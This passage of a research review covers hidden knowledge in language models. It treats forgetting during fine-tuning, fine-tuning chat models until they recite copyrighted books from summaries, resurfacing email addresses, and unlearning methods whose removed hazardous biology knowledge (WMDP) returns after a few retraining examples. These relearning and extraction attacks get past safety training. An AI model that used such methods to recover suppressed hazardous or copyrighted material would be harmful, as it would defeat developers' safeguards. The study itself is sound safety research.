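Preventing the collapse does little to stop the erosion. In one test, the researchers blocked the shared part of the weight change at every step. Recall did not collapse, but it ended at 45% after 5,000 steps, compared with 51% without the intervention. In another, they rehearsed 16 of the 128 old facts throughout fine-tuning, much as Hinton and Plaut retrained on some of their old pairings. This raised the lowest point in recall of the other 112 facts from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

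### Removing the shift from a small Transformer

The small network shows that the mechanism is possible, but a Transformer might lose its answers for another reason. Palit and colleagues therefore returned to the Transformer trained on biographies and split the change in its scores for each old fact into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here c(t) is the average change over all of group A's facts about the same attribute, and v_a(t) is the remainder, which is specific to fact a. If fine-tuning had erased the facts one by one, most of the damage would be in v_a(t), and subtracting c(t) would not help.

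Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. In the version with feedforward layers, the subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. Because c(t) is an average over 2,000 people with randomly chosen answers, it is very unlikely to have supplied the missing answers.

With only the common part, c(t), kept, recall also collapsed and recovered, but the collapse was shallower than in the trained model. The individual changes alone did not make recall collapse in either version. The common part brings old answers close to losing, and the individual changes then make many of them lose.

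The theory also links the start of the recovery to progress on the new facts rather than to the number of training steps. In five runs with different learning rates and batch sizes, recall of group A reached its lowest point between step 34 and step 100, but the model always knew between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. That range is not universal, since with 125 new people instead of 500, recall began to recover when the model knew 89% of the new facts. In the small network, the shift always peaked when the individual margin turned positive, regardless of the number of new facts. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, which the equations do not explain.

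### The same test in a pretrained language model

The researchers had designed the biographies so that the theory's conditions held. To test whether the collapse also occurs with ordinary knowledge, they used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on real text. They tracked 422 facts, such as the locations of companies' headquarters, that the model had recalled correctly in an initial check. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it either on facts about 250 invented people or on the manufacturers of real but little-known products. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

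Recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% before it collapsed. In every case that improved, the model had already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers but had given some other continuation of the sentence a higher probability. The fine-tuning texts always put the answer at that point in the sentence, so the model learned to give an answer there.

The questions about these facts varied too much in form for the researchers to subtract an average from the scores, so they changed the weights instead. The change in a weight matrix during fine-tuning is a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. The singular value decomposition finds these components and sorts them by size. In the theory, all new facts write their common error along the same list μ, so the common shift should at first dominate the largest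 component, called the top singular direction.

They removed this component from the change in each of 112 weight matrices. As a control, they instead removed a random component of the same size. Before fine-tuning, recall of the old facts was 87%.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | With top direction removed | With random direction removed | New facts recalled | New facts with top direction removed |
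|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the top direction of the update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction had no effect. This control is weak, though, because a small random change to a large matrix usually has little effect. Removing another large component of the update would be a stronger test.

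The edit does more than undo some of the training. That was a possible explanation, because removing part of an update moves the weights back towards the original model, and the edited model also recalled fewer of the new facts. The researchers therefore compared the edited model with an earlier stage of training at which the model recalled equally many new facts. For the products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the earlier one 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, the figures were 79% and 72%.

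Because the edit uses the original weights, it is weaker evidence of storage than a recovery during training on new facts alone. The edit does show that much of the damage was in one component, which made up only about 15% of a typical update's squared size.

### Why recall recovered for invented people but not for real products

After training on invented people, recall of the old facts began to recover without the edit. After training on products, recall of the old facts kept falling even when the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to how much of the answer can be inferred from a name. The researchers assigned the invented people's employers and birth cities at random, so neither can be inferred from a person's name, whereas the name of a car model suggests that the manufacturer is a carmaker.

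With random answers, the shared direction stops being useful once it has moved the predictions to the right group of answers. The model then has to learn each fact separately, and the shift becomes a hindrance. With products, the shared direction can also help the model choose among manufacturers. In the formula, the shared margin stays positive, so the shift never goes away. The model also learned the products faster, knowing 46% of them at step 80 compared with 3% of the facts about invented people. Using what facts have in common may therefore help the model learn new facts but also keep old ones inaccessible for longer.

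The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of new facts differ in other ways. The invented people's attributes came from a pool of 66 answers, while the products had 407 manufacturers. A cleaner comparison would use the same products twice, once with their real manufacturers and once with the manufacturers shuffled.

Palit and colleagues call their small network deliberately extreme. They expect the recovery driven by normalisation to be weaker on real data, though they think the collapse may be more general. They tested only one small pretrained model.

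### Do the lower layers cause the loss?

Zheng and colleagues had earlier offered a different explanation, based on the directions in which training changes the weights. They measured the angle between weight updates from different stages of their biography experiment, which is near zero when two updates change the weights in the same space and near 90 degrees when they are almost unrelated. The first 150 training steps on new people, when recall of the old facts collapsed, changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question-answering practice. Later steps changed them in a very different space, especially in the lower layers, which process the input first.

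Their theory concerns the later, nearly orthogonal updates. If a layer turns input X into output Y = WX, and training adds ΔW to its weights, the output changes by ΔY = ΔWX. Suppose the update is exactly orthogonal to the old weights, so that WᵀΔW = 0. Then

YᵀΔY = XᵀWᵀΔWX = 0

The change is at right angles to all of the layer's previous outputs. Zheng and colleagues argue that such a change can disrupt the model's answers while leaving most of the old representation in place. They also derive an upper limit on the total change. This limit grows with the number of layers because changes in lower layers carry over into higher ones, which led them to try freezing the lower layers.

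Freezing the lowest seven layers, and stopping once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%, raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The best of the other methods that used no stored old data reached about 23% while keeping accuracy on the new questions above 99%. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised final accuracy on the old questions to 77%.

Freezing the lower layers prevented some of the loss, but more than half of the old answers remained inaccessible, even though the recovery runs had shown that nearly all the facts were still in the weights. The gain may not be specific to the lower layers, because freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it. Testing this would require freezing the same number of upper layers.

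Freezing layers can also make it harder for a model to learn new material. In a test where Llama 3 8B Instruct learned a series of factual edits, freezing the lowest layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing the lowest three layers throughout reduced it to 54%.

The theory of orthogonal updates does not fully explain the collapse, because most of those updates came after the collapse. The theory also leaves out normalisation, which reverses the shift in the newer account. It may better explain why the old answers stayed hidden. Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift they describe may be one concrete form of what Zheng and colleagues call a loss of task alignment.

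The two sets of results do not fit together perfectly, though. Zheng and colleagues took their old and new people from a single dataset, so the new answers presumably covered the same range as the old ones. Under that condition, Palit and colleagues saw only a slow decline, not the collapse that Zheng and colleagues found. One difference is that Zheng and colleagues' model learned to answer questions in a separate stage after pretraining, while Palit and colleagues' model learned all its old facts in a single stage. The collapse might have come from a change in how the model processes questions rather than in which answers it tends to give.

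A claim from late 2025 is that task alignment is only a few tokens deep, meaning it mainly affects how an answer begins. This would fit the toy example, where a wrong first choice stops the model from giving a fact it could otherwise give. But Palit and colleagues scored only the first token, so their results don't cover the rest of the answer. Zheng and colleagues also scored complete answers, but a model that starts with the wrong token will usually get the whole answer wrong. One could test the claim by supplying the correct first token and checking whether the model completes the answer. Running the same test on a control model would show how often that token is enough to guess the answer.

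### Do newer repair methods support the account?

If a common shift causes much of the damage, methods that repair fine-tuned models might work by removing it, but one method appears to keep it. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) also split the change in each weight matrix into its singular directions, but they kept the largest ones and discarded the rest. In one matrix, they kept only 30 of 3,072 directions. They regard the large directions as what the model learned from the new task, and the many small ones as noise from training.

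They tested the method on two models, each fine-tuned separately on seven tasks. On the benchmarks where fine-tuning had lowered the score by at least three points, the repair recovered 81% of the loss on average. In the most extreme case, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions had cut its score on a set of math word problems from 93% to 1%, and the repair brought it back to 82%.

This result may differ from the OLMo result, where the largest direction held much of the damage, because the two teams looked at different stages of training. In the biography Transformers, the largest direction matched the common shift less and less during training, so after a full course of fine-tuning it may mostly reflect the new task. One team also measured benchmark scores, while the other measured recall of particular facts.

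The repair also provides little evidence about which part of the update caused the damage. Simply averaging the original and fine-tuned weights recovered 76% of the losses overall, and in the medical case it brought the word-problem score back to 86%. Both methods move the model a long way back towards weights that still had the lost abilities. Abro and Tahir show that one can undo much of the damage and keep most of what the model learned, but their results neither confirm nor rule out a common shift. Applying both edits to the same models throughout training would test this more directly.

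The second method uses a measurement very close to the common shift. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' hidden states at each layer over 150 general prompts, and called the result a fingerprint. A separate network, trained on other fine-tuned models, used the fingerprint to generate a small add-on that corrects the fine-tuned model's final hidden states.

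In the main test, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks. For the Qwen2.5-7B models, the repair raised the average from about 54 points after fine-tuning to 61. A single add-on for all models, made without fingerprints, scored 2.2 points lower. The fingerprints helped tailor the repair, but roughly two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on them.

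The repair may also have taught the models something new. Tang and colleagues trained the add-ons on thousands of labelled examples, mostly from the benchmarks they used for testing, though not on the test questions. On one set of science questions, the original Qwen model scored 51%, a version fine-tuned on legal contracts scored 54%, and the repaired version scored 65%. Because the repaired version outscored the original, the gain cannot just be recovery of an ability that fine-tuning had hidden.

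## Do chat models still hold texts that they no longer recite?

It was hard to tell whether the repaired models of Tang and colleagues had recovered knowledge or learned it anew. This is easier to tell with long passages of text, because a model can't guess a page of a novel word for word the way it can guess the answer to a science question. If fine-tuning on other texts leads a model to produce such a page, the weights must already have contained it.

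Language models memorise some of their pretraining data, especially texts that appear in it many times. Developers train chat models not to recite copyrighted books, and some also add filters that block matching output without changing the model's weights. Training does change the weights, so it could in principle remove the memorised text.

### An experiment with 81 books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested the chat models GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. All three models now have successors. The researchers cut each book into passages of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words. They fine-tuned the models to expand such summaries into the original passages, then tested them on summaries of other books. The test prompts named the author and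 described the events, but did not include the passage itself.

For 30 of the test books, the fine-tuning data came from other books by the same author. For the other 51 books, by 32 authors, it came only from novels by Haruki Murakami. As in the biography experiment, the fine-tuning did not supply the tested answers.

The researchers measured the results with book memorization coverage, or bmc@k, where k is the shortest match that counts. They set k to five words. The model writes 100 versions of each passage, and the calculation has three steps:

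1. Compare every version with the whole book, and find each run of five or more consecutive words that appears in both.
2. Remove any words that belong to a phrase of at least five words in the summary, because the model could have copied them from the prompt. Discard what is left of a run if it is now shorter than five words.
3. Combine the remaining runs from all versions of all passages, and calculate

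bmc@5 = (words of the book covered by at least one run) / (all words of the book)

Suppose a book has 20 words. One version matches words 1 to 7, another matches words 6 to 12, and a third matches words 15 to 18. The third match doesn't count because it is shorter than five words. The other two cover words 1 to 12, so bmc@5 is 60%, even though no version matched more than seven words in a row. If the summary had included words 1 to 5, only two words of the first match would remain, too few to count. Coverage would then be 7 words out of 20, or 35%.

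Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% on the 81 books and never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of them. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.54% on the 51 books by other authors.

These two averages cover different models and different books. Liu and colleagues measured a full baseline only for GPT-4o, because of the cost. They report that the other two models behaved similarly in a preliminary test. On the same 51 books, GPT-4o alone rose from about 7.6% to 50.5%, so the mismatch makes little difference to the size of the increase.

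Models fine-tuned on the same author's books averaged only 35.24%. That doesn't mean Murakami's novels are better training data, because the 51 books include many bestsellers, and coverage was generally higher for books with more ratings on the website Goodreads.

### Recall or imitation?

The Murakami runs make it unlikely that the long matches arose because fine-tuning taught the models to imitate a novelist so well that they sometimes chose the same words. Murakami's novels contain nothing that would let a model work out pages of *The Hunger Games*. Fine-tuned GPT-4o produced 467 consecutive words of that book in a single output.

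The choice of Murakami also mattered little. In repeat tests with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, coverage differed from the Murakami runs by about 3% on average. How much a model recited depended mainly on the book being tested.

Another possible explanation, that the summaries revealed too much, has little support. The summaries kept the characters' names and the order of events, and on average contained about a fifth of the main words in the original passage. If this explained the results, passages with more revealing summaries should have produced longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the researchers found almost no such relationship. Every correlation was between −0.09 and 0.09, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

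The models also often recited a different part of the book from the one summarized in the prompt. For GPT-4o, this was true of 39.9% of the distinct matches longer than 20 words. With *Midnight's Children*, summaries of 23 different passages all led to text from one other passage in the novel. A summary can't have supplied the wording of a passage it didn't describe. The recited passage tended to be related in meaning to the summary. In 42.5% of cases it was in the 10% of the book most similar to the prompt, compared with 9.7% for randomly chosen passages.

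The researchers then varied the fine-tuning data and tested each resulting model on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Novels by Virginia Woolf, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's. The same number of machine-written stories, credited to an invented author, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long matches.

Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to pretraining. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, while the machine-written stories probably were not. On this account, fine-tuning on Woolf teaches a model to draw on text it has stored, because doing so reduces its error. When fine-tuned on the machine-written stories, the model has no stored text to draw on, so it learns to make something up. This resembles the earlier proposal by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that fine-tuning changes which task a model attempts.

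The explanation is plausible, but the comparison used only one test book, and machine-written stories also differ from published novels in style. Fine-tuning on human-written novels published after the models' pretraining would separate the effect of style from the effect of having seen the texts in pretraining.

### How much of the coverage is recall?

Most of the 48.54% average coverage comes from short matches, so it does not show that the models can recite half of each book. In the Murakami runs, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. As a share of the books' full text, roughly 6% was in matches of at least 20 words, and less than 3% was in matches of at least 50.

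Short matches are weak evidence because each model writes 100 versions of each passage, or about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage can still guess each next word correctly half the time, which is generous. Its chance of getting five particular words in a row is 1 in 32, so it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. That chance falls to about 1 in 10,000 for 20 words and about 1 in 11 trillion for 50 words.

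Liu and colleagues used pairs of unrelated books to estimate how much text would match by chance. When they compared the books directly, matches covered an average of 0.90% of the text. When they compared one book with the fine-tuned models' outputs for the other, average coverage was 11.10%. That is higher than GPT-4o's 7.36% before fine-tuning, when its outputs were compared with the correct books. So some of the increase after fine-tuning probably comes from the models writing more like novelists and using more of the same stock phrases.

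Even 11.10% may underestimate the effect of chance. A summary of the right book leads a model towards the right names and scenes, which makes accidental matches more likely than in outputs written for an unrelated book. A better control would be a book that none of the models could have read, but all 81 test books came out before the models' training data ended.

The results for individual books are more informative than the average. The table gives figures for GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on Murakami.

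| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest match in one output after fine-tuning | Distinct matches over 20 words after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *Eat Pray Love* | 7.2% | 41.1% | 171 words | 152 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Portnoy's Complaint* | 4.0% | 20.1% | 20 words | 0 |

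*Eat Pray Love* and *The Love Hypothesis* have nearly the same coverage, but only *Eat Pray Love* has matches long enough to be convincing evidence of memorisation. On 7 of the 51 books, fine-tuned GPT-4o never reproduced more than 20 consecutive words, yet its coverage of those books averaged about 35%. The model may have memorised fragments of them, but short matches alone can't establish that. Matches of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. Chance can't explain that much long matching text, so GPT-4o must have stored much of the book.

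Coverage was also very similar across the three models, with per-book scores correlating at 0.90 or higher. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' training data overlapped. Shared data is a likely cause, especially of the long matches, but books full of common phrases would also score higher with every model.

### One model at three stages of training

Liu and colleagues could not check how much GPT-4o recited before it became a chat model, because its developer has not released the base version. Meta has released both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers tested both on the same books. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on Murakami and tested it again.

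The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with stretches of up to 2,680 words. The instruction-tuned model's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although all the fine-tuning text was in English.

This is the most direct evidence that chat training suppresses memorised text. The base model's results show that the text was in the weights before chat training, and Murakami's novels could not have supplied it again.

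The recovery fell short of the base model's best result, but that alone doesn't prove that the rest was gone. The same is true of the shortfall in Zhang and colleagues' restored models.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of instruction tuning made the difference. The models refuse to recite long passages when asked directly, but these prompts asked for a passage in an author's style, and new prose is a reasonable response to that. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o responded to the summaries with original scenes that followed the plot. The low scores may come partly from ordinary training in following instructions, rather than from training aimed at protecting copyright.

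### Can personal data resurface in the same way?

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports that email addresses can start to appear in a model's output long after the model trained on them. The researchers inserted real addresses into encyclopedia articles, each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on those articles. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the training. They then prompted each checkpoint with 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched its continuations for the addresses.

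Some addresses did not appear at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on them but did at a later one. The researchers call this *assisted memorization*, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses in their experiments. Other addresses appeared, disappeared and then came back.

The later training text seems to have triggered this assisted memorization. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 addresses memorized this way, removed the training text that overlapped with the names in them, and repeated that stage of training. Only 10 of the addresses still appeared.

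Email addresses that reappear are weaker evidence of hidden storage than the long passages from books. Many addresses combine a person's name with a company's domain, so later text containing the same name could either bring back a stored address or help the model construct one. A control model trained only on the later text could separate these possibilities. The prompts were also random, so an address that did not appear at one checkpoint may have needed a different prompt.

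The researchers warn that fine-tuning may expose personal data from pretraining. Their main experiment doesn't test this directly, because they added the addresses during fine-tuning. They checked beforehand that the original models did not produce any of these addresses when given the same prompts.

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026), which Liu and colleagues cite as showing a similar effect, concerns a different problem. It found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make an assistant reveal personal information where it shouldn't. Models trained on examples of an assistant that used private files without asking for confirmation lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy on a test of when to share personal information. That information was already in the model's prompt or in saved notes from earlier conversations. As Goel and colleagues point out, the models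 failed to judge what was appropriate to share, which doesn't involve recovering training data.

### Do the weights contain copies?

In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement (both quoted by Liu and colleagues). In a later submission reported by TechSpot, OpenAI said that its models learn patterns from works and that it trains them not to replicate those works for the public. The experiments contradict the claim that models keep only general patterns, at least for the books with long matches, because a model that can produce hundreds of consecutive words from a summary must store enough information to reconstruct them. The results are compatible with a narrower reading of the companies' statements, since a model's weights are numbers and do not include a text file of *Coraline*.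 Borkar and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, accept that models can generate memorised training data, but explicitly avoid saying that a model "contains" a copy of it. The Copyright Office uses the word more broadly, according to *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. It holds that weights can contain copies of memorised works even if nobody can read the text in them directly, as long as a machine can reproduce it.

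## Do methods meant to delete knowledge delete it?

Unlike chat training, which has many aims, unlearning methods are designed only to remove specific knowledge. Developers fine-tune a model to forget one set of data (the *forget set*), such as everything about one person, while keeping its performance on other data (the *retain set*). Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs too much, so developers try to approximate that result with a short round of fine-tuning.

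Tests from 2024 to 2026 indicate that the common methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than delete it. This is partly because of what they train a model to do.

### What the training rewards

Fine-tuning lowers a number called the loss. According to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey, most unlearning methods of this kind use a loss of the form

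J(θ) = λ_f L_f(θ) + λ_r L_r(θ) + γΩ(θ, θ₀)

where θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for the original ones. L_f falls as the model appears to forget, L_r falls as it does better on the retain set, and Ω is an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. The factors λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts. No term measures whether the weights still contain the information.

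*Gradient ascent* is the simplest method. It reverses ordinary training by making the forget set's answers less likely. Its loss is

L_GA = E_F[log π_θ(y|x)]

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and E_F is the average over the forget set. This loss depends only on the answer's probability, and a model can lower that probability by raising the scores of other answers. In the earlier toy example, Boston's probability fell from 92% to 9% in this way. That would lower the loss from about −0.08 to −2.4, although Boston's own score stayed the same.

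The loss used in gradient ascent also has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point out that gradient ascent keeps changing the model just as strongly after an answer has become very unlikely. In their experiments, the model soon lost its general abilities and wrote gibberish.

*Gradient difference* adds a term for the retain set:

L_GD = E_F[log π_θ(y|x)] − E_R[log π_θ(y|x)]

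where E_R is the average over the retain set. The model now has to give unlikely answers on one set and likely answers on the other. Removing the facts would achieve this, but so would learning to recognise questions from the forget set and lower the scores of their answers. The loss does not favour removal over this shortcut.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is Zhang, Lin and colleagues' own method. It compares the current probability of an answer with its probability in the original model, π_ref:

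L_NPO = (2/β) E_F[log(1 + (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β)]

The number β sets how quickly the pressure eases. For each example, the push is the same as in gradient ascent but multiplied by

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start of training, the two probabilities are equal and W is 1. With β at 1, W drops to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as before. As β approaches zero, W stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. The drop in W makes NPO much more stable than gradient ascent, but it also nearly stops training once the answer is unlikely, regardless of what the model's weights still contain.

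*Representation misdirection* (RMU) works on hidden states instead of answers. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, it pushes the hidden states of forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and holds those of retain-set text close to their original values. With h_θ(x) as the hidden state at a chosen layer, the loss is

L_RMU = E_F‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α E_R‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

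Here u is the random direction, c sets how far to push, h_ref(x) is the original model's hidden state, and α sets the weight of the retain term. Later layers receive a scrambled input and cannot produce the answer, but the loss does not require any change to the weights that store it. An early version of the method, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), changed only three layers, so any part of a fact stored in the other layers was unchanged.

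*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports using a direction associated with true statements as the target, instead of a random one. Two models still unlearned the hazardous material, and they also did better on a test of truthfulness.

### Two standard test sets

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides a test set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, researchers can easily make a control model by fine-tuning another copy on only the remaining authors.

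TOFU's main score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test for differences between the outputs of the unlearned model and the control. Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then finds no clear difference. None of the methods Maini and colleagues first tried was effective. Zhang, Lin and colleagues later found that NPO with an added retain term was the only method they tested that passed when the model had to forget 10% of the data, while largely preserving its other abilities. But the score compares only outputs, so a model that suppresses the facts without deleting them can pass.

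WMDP, the test set from Li and colleagues, has four-choice questions on hazardous subjects in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their early version of RMU cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. On the general test MMLU, accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its introductory virology, so the method was less precise than that average suggests.

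### A few examples bring the answers back

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, retrained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on very small amounts of text. For comparison, they included a version trained to refuse questions on the hazardous subjects, which is not thought to remove the knowledge. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

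| Method | Before retraining | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Five examples undid about 94% of the drop RMU caused, but they could not have taught the model the answers to most of the 1,273 questions. With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models recovered fully. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge had not been deleted, because the retain set excludes the hazardous material by design. By this test, RMU was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training.

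Part of the rise may not reflect recovered hazardous facts, because general biology knowledge can help a model rule out wrong options, and RMU may have disrupted that knowledge too. Deeb and Roger tested on facts they had kept out of the retraining data and also found that unlearned knowledge returned.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested for answers that a model could hardly guess. They used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten TOFU authors. They then retrained it on other questions about the same authors, leaving out every mention of one book by each. One omitted book was *Le Petit Sultan*. The unlearned model had given its title as "Tensor Law", but the retrained model gave the right one. Since the title is invented and was not in the retraining text, it must still have been in the weights.

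In a similar test on Harry Potter, the model produced the name Hermione Granger again after retraining on passages that never mentioned her. Retraining on public articles about general biology also restored answers to WMDP questions. For one question, a GPT-4 judge scored the model's answer at 8 before unlearning, 1 after unlearning and 8 again after retraining.

In the tests with missing titles and names, more than 70% of attempts succeeded after light unlearning, but fewer succeeded after longer unlearning. The information might have started to disappear, or the model might only have suppressed it more strongly.

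A later experiment on TOFU shows how easily one could mistake stronger suppression for removal. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama 2 7B Chat forget ten authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They tried two kinds of retraining data: other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

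Training on name questions about different authors recovered more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors, under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author questions recovered nothing, while the name questions recovered names within a few steps. Anyone who had tried only the same-author questions would have concluded that the names were gone. The result fits Zheng and colleagues' idea of lost task alignment, since training on one type of question restored answers that were not in the training data.

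Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier claim that recovery depends mainly on how close the retraining text is in topic to the deleted knowledge. In the earlier comparison, larger sets of text had received more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and used each set's best result during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. Even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as passages about the books did.

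The filler result may overstate how much knowledge returned. Its score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, which could rise simply because a model that had been writing gibberish became fluent again. The test with authors' names avoids this problem because it required the exact name.

One proposed remedy is to paraphrase the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning. This reduced how much of the knowledge could be recovered and did less damage to the model's other abilities. However, the model may only have learned to suppress the answers to more kinds of question.

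*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also found that, on the TOFU benchmark, models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers quickly regained the knowledge when retrained on the forget set. The paper's new method slowed relearning, but models unlearned with it still learned the answers faster than a control model that had never seen them.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the fragility of unlearning to the dominant components of hidden states, the directions in which those states vary most. Unlearning mainly changes these components, and retraining easily changes them back. Palit and colleagues had similarly found that much of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning lay in a single large component. The paper instead targets unlearning at the minor components and reports less recovery on WMDP. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*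 (2026) also concludes that unlearning may be closer to suppression than removal, and a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression.

### Does unlearning add inhibition?

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that unlearning leaves the neurons that carry a fact largely intact and trains others to counteract them. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero, or it could make another neuron subtract 5. The answer's score would be the same either way, but in the second case, later training that disturbs the subtracting neuron would bring the answer back.

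Yang and colleagues call the inhibiting units *spurious unlearning neurons*. Unlearning does not enlarge the network, so these are existing neurons that take on a new role. A neuron here means a single number in the model's internal representation, and its influence on an answer is

A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's value and ∂P/∂h is the rate at which the answer's probability P changes with that value. A neuron with value 2 and a rate of 0.1 has an influence of 0.2. If the rate were −0.1, its influence would be −0.2, and it would be holding the answer back.

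The researchers compared influences before and after unlearning. Removing knowledge should mainly reduce the positive influences, but across the methods they tested, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. This evidence is indirect because the formula describes the effect of small changes to a neuron, which may differ from the effect of switching it off.

They also tested recovery in Llama 3.2 3B, using facts about celebrities. After unlearning the facts, they retrained the model on 10% or 30% of the forget set, or on 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and tested it on facts that were not in the retraining data. The original model had answered 91.9% of the forget-set questions correctly. The table gives accuracy after retraining.

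| Unlearning method | 10% of forget set | 30% of forget set | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| SSIUU (proposed remedy) | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Yang and colleagues list accuracy before retraining as 0%, but they stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, the level of random guessing. They apparently scored only the questions that the unlearned model got wrong. If so, a retrained model could get some of them right just by guessing differently. The large recoveries after gradient ascent and RMU are well above what guessing would produce, but figures below about 33% do not show that facts returned. Many of the percentages also match fractions with small denominators, such as 13/19 for 68.4%, which suggests that the tests contained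 only a few dozen questions.

SSIUU, the proposed remedy, adds a penalty to the gradient difference loss:

L + λ Σ_{i∈I⁻} Σ_{(x,y)∈F} ‖A_i(t−1) − A_i(t)‖

Here I⁻ is the set of neurons with negative influence, F is the forget set, A_i(t) is the influence of neuron i at training step t, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the penalty discourages changes in negative influence, training has to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening the neurons that support it.

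In Llama, the SSIUU model recovered the least in all three tests and kept 84.7% accuracy on the retain set, compared with 81.0% for gradient difference. It recovered only a few points less than NPO, a difference too small to mean much in such a small test. The difference was larger in Qwen2.5 3B, where retraining on 30% of the forget set brought accuracy to 29.4% with SSIUU and 47.9% with NPO. SSIUU is a promising attempt at removal, but a different kind of retraining might still recover the facts, as the name questions did in TOFU.

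### Forgetting that stops at the training examples

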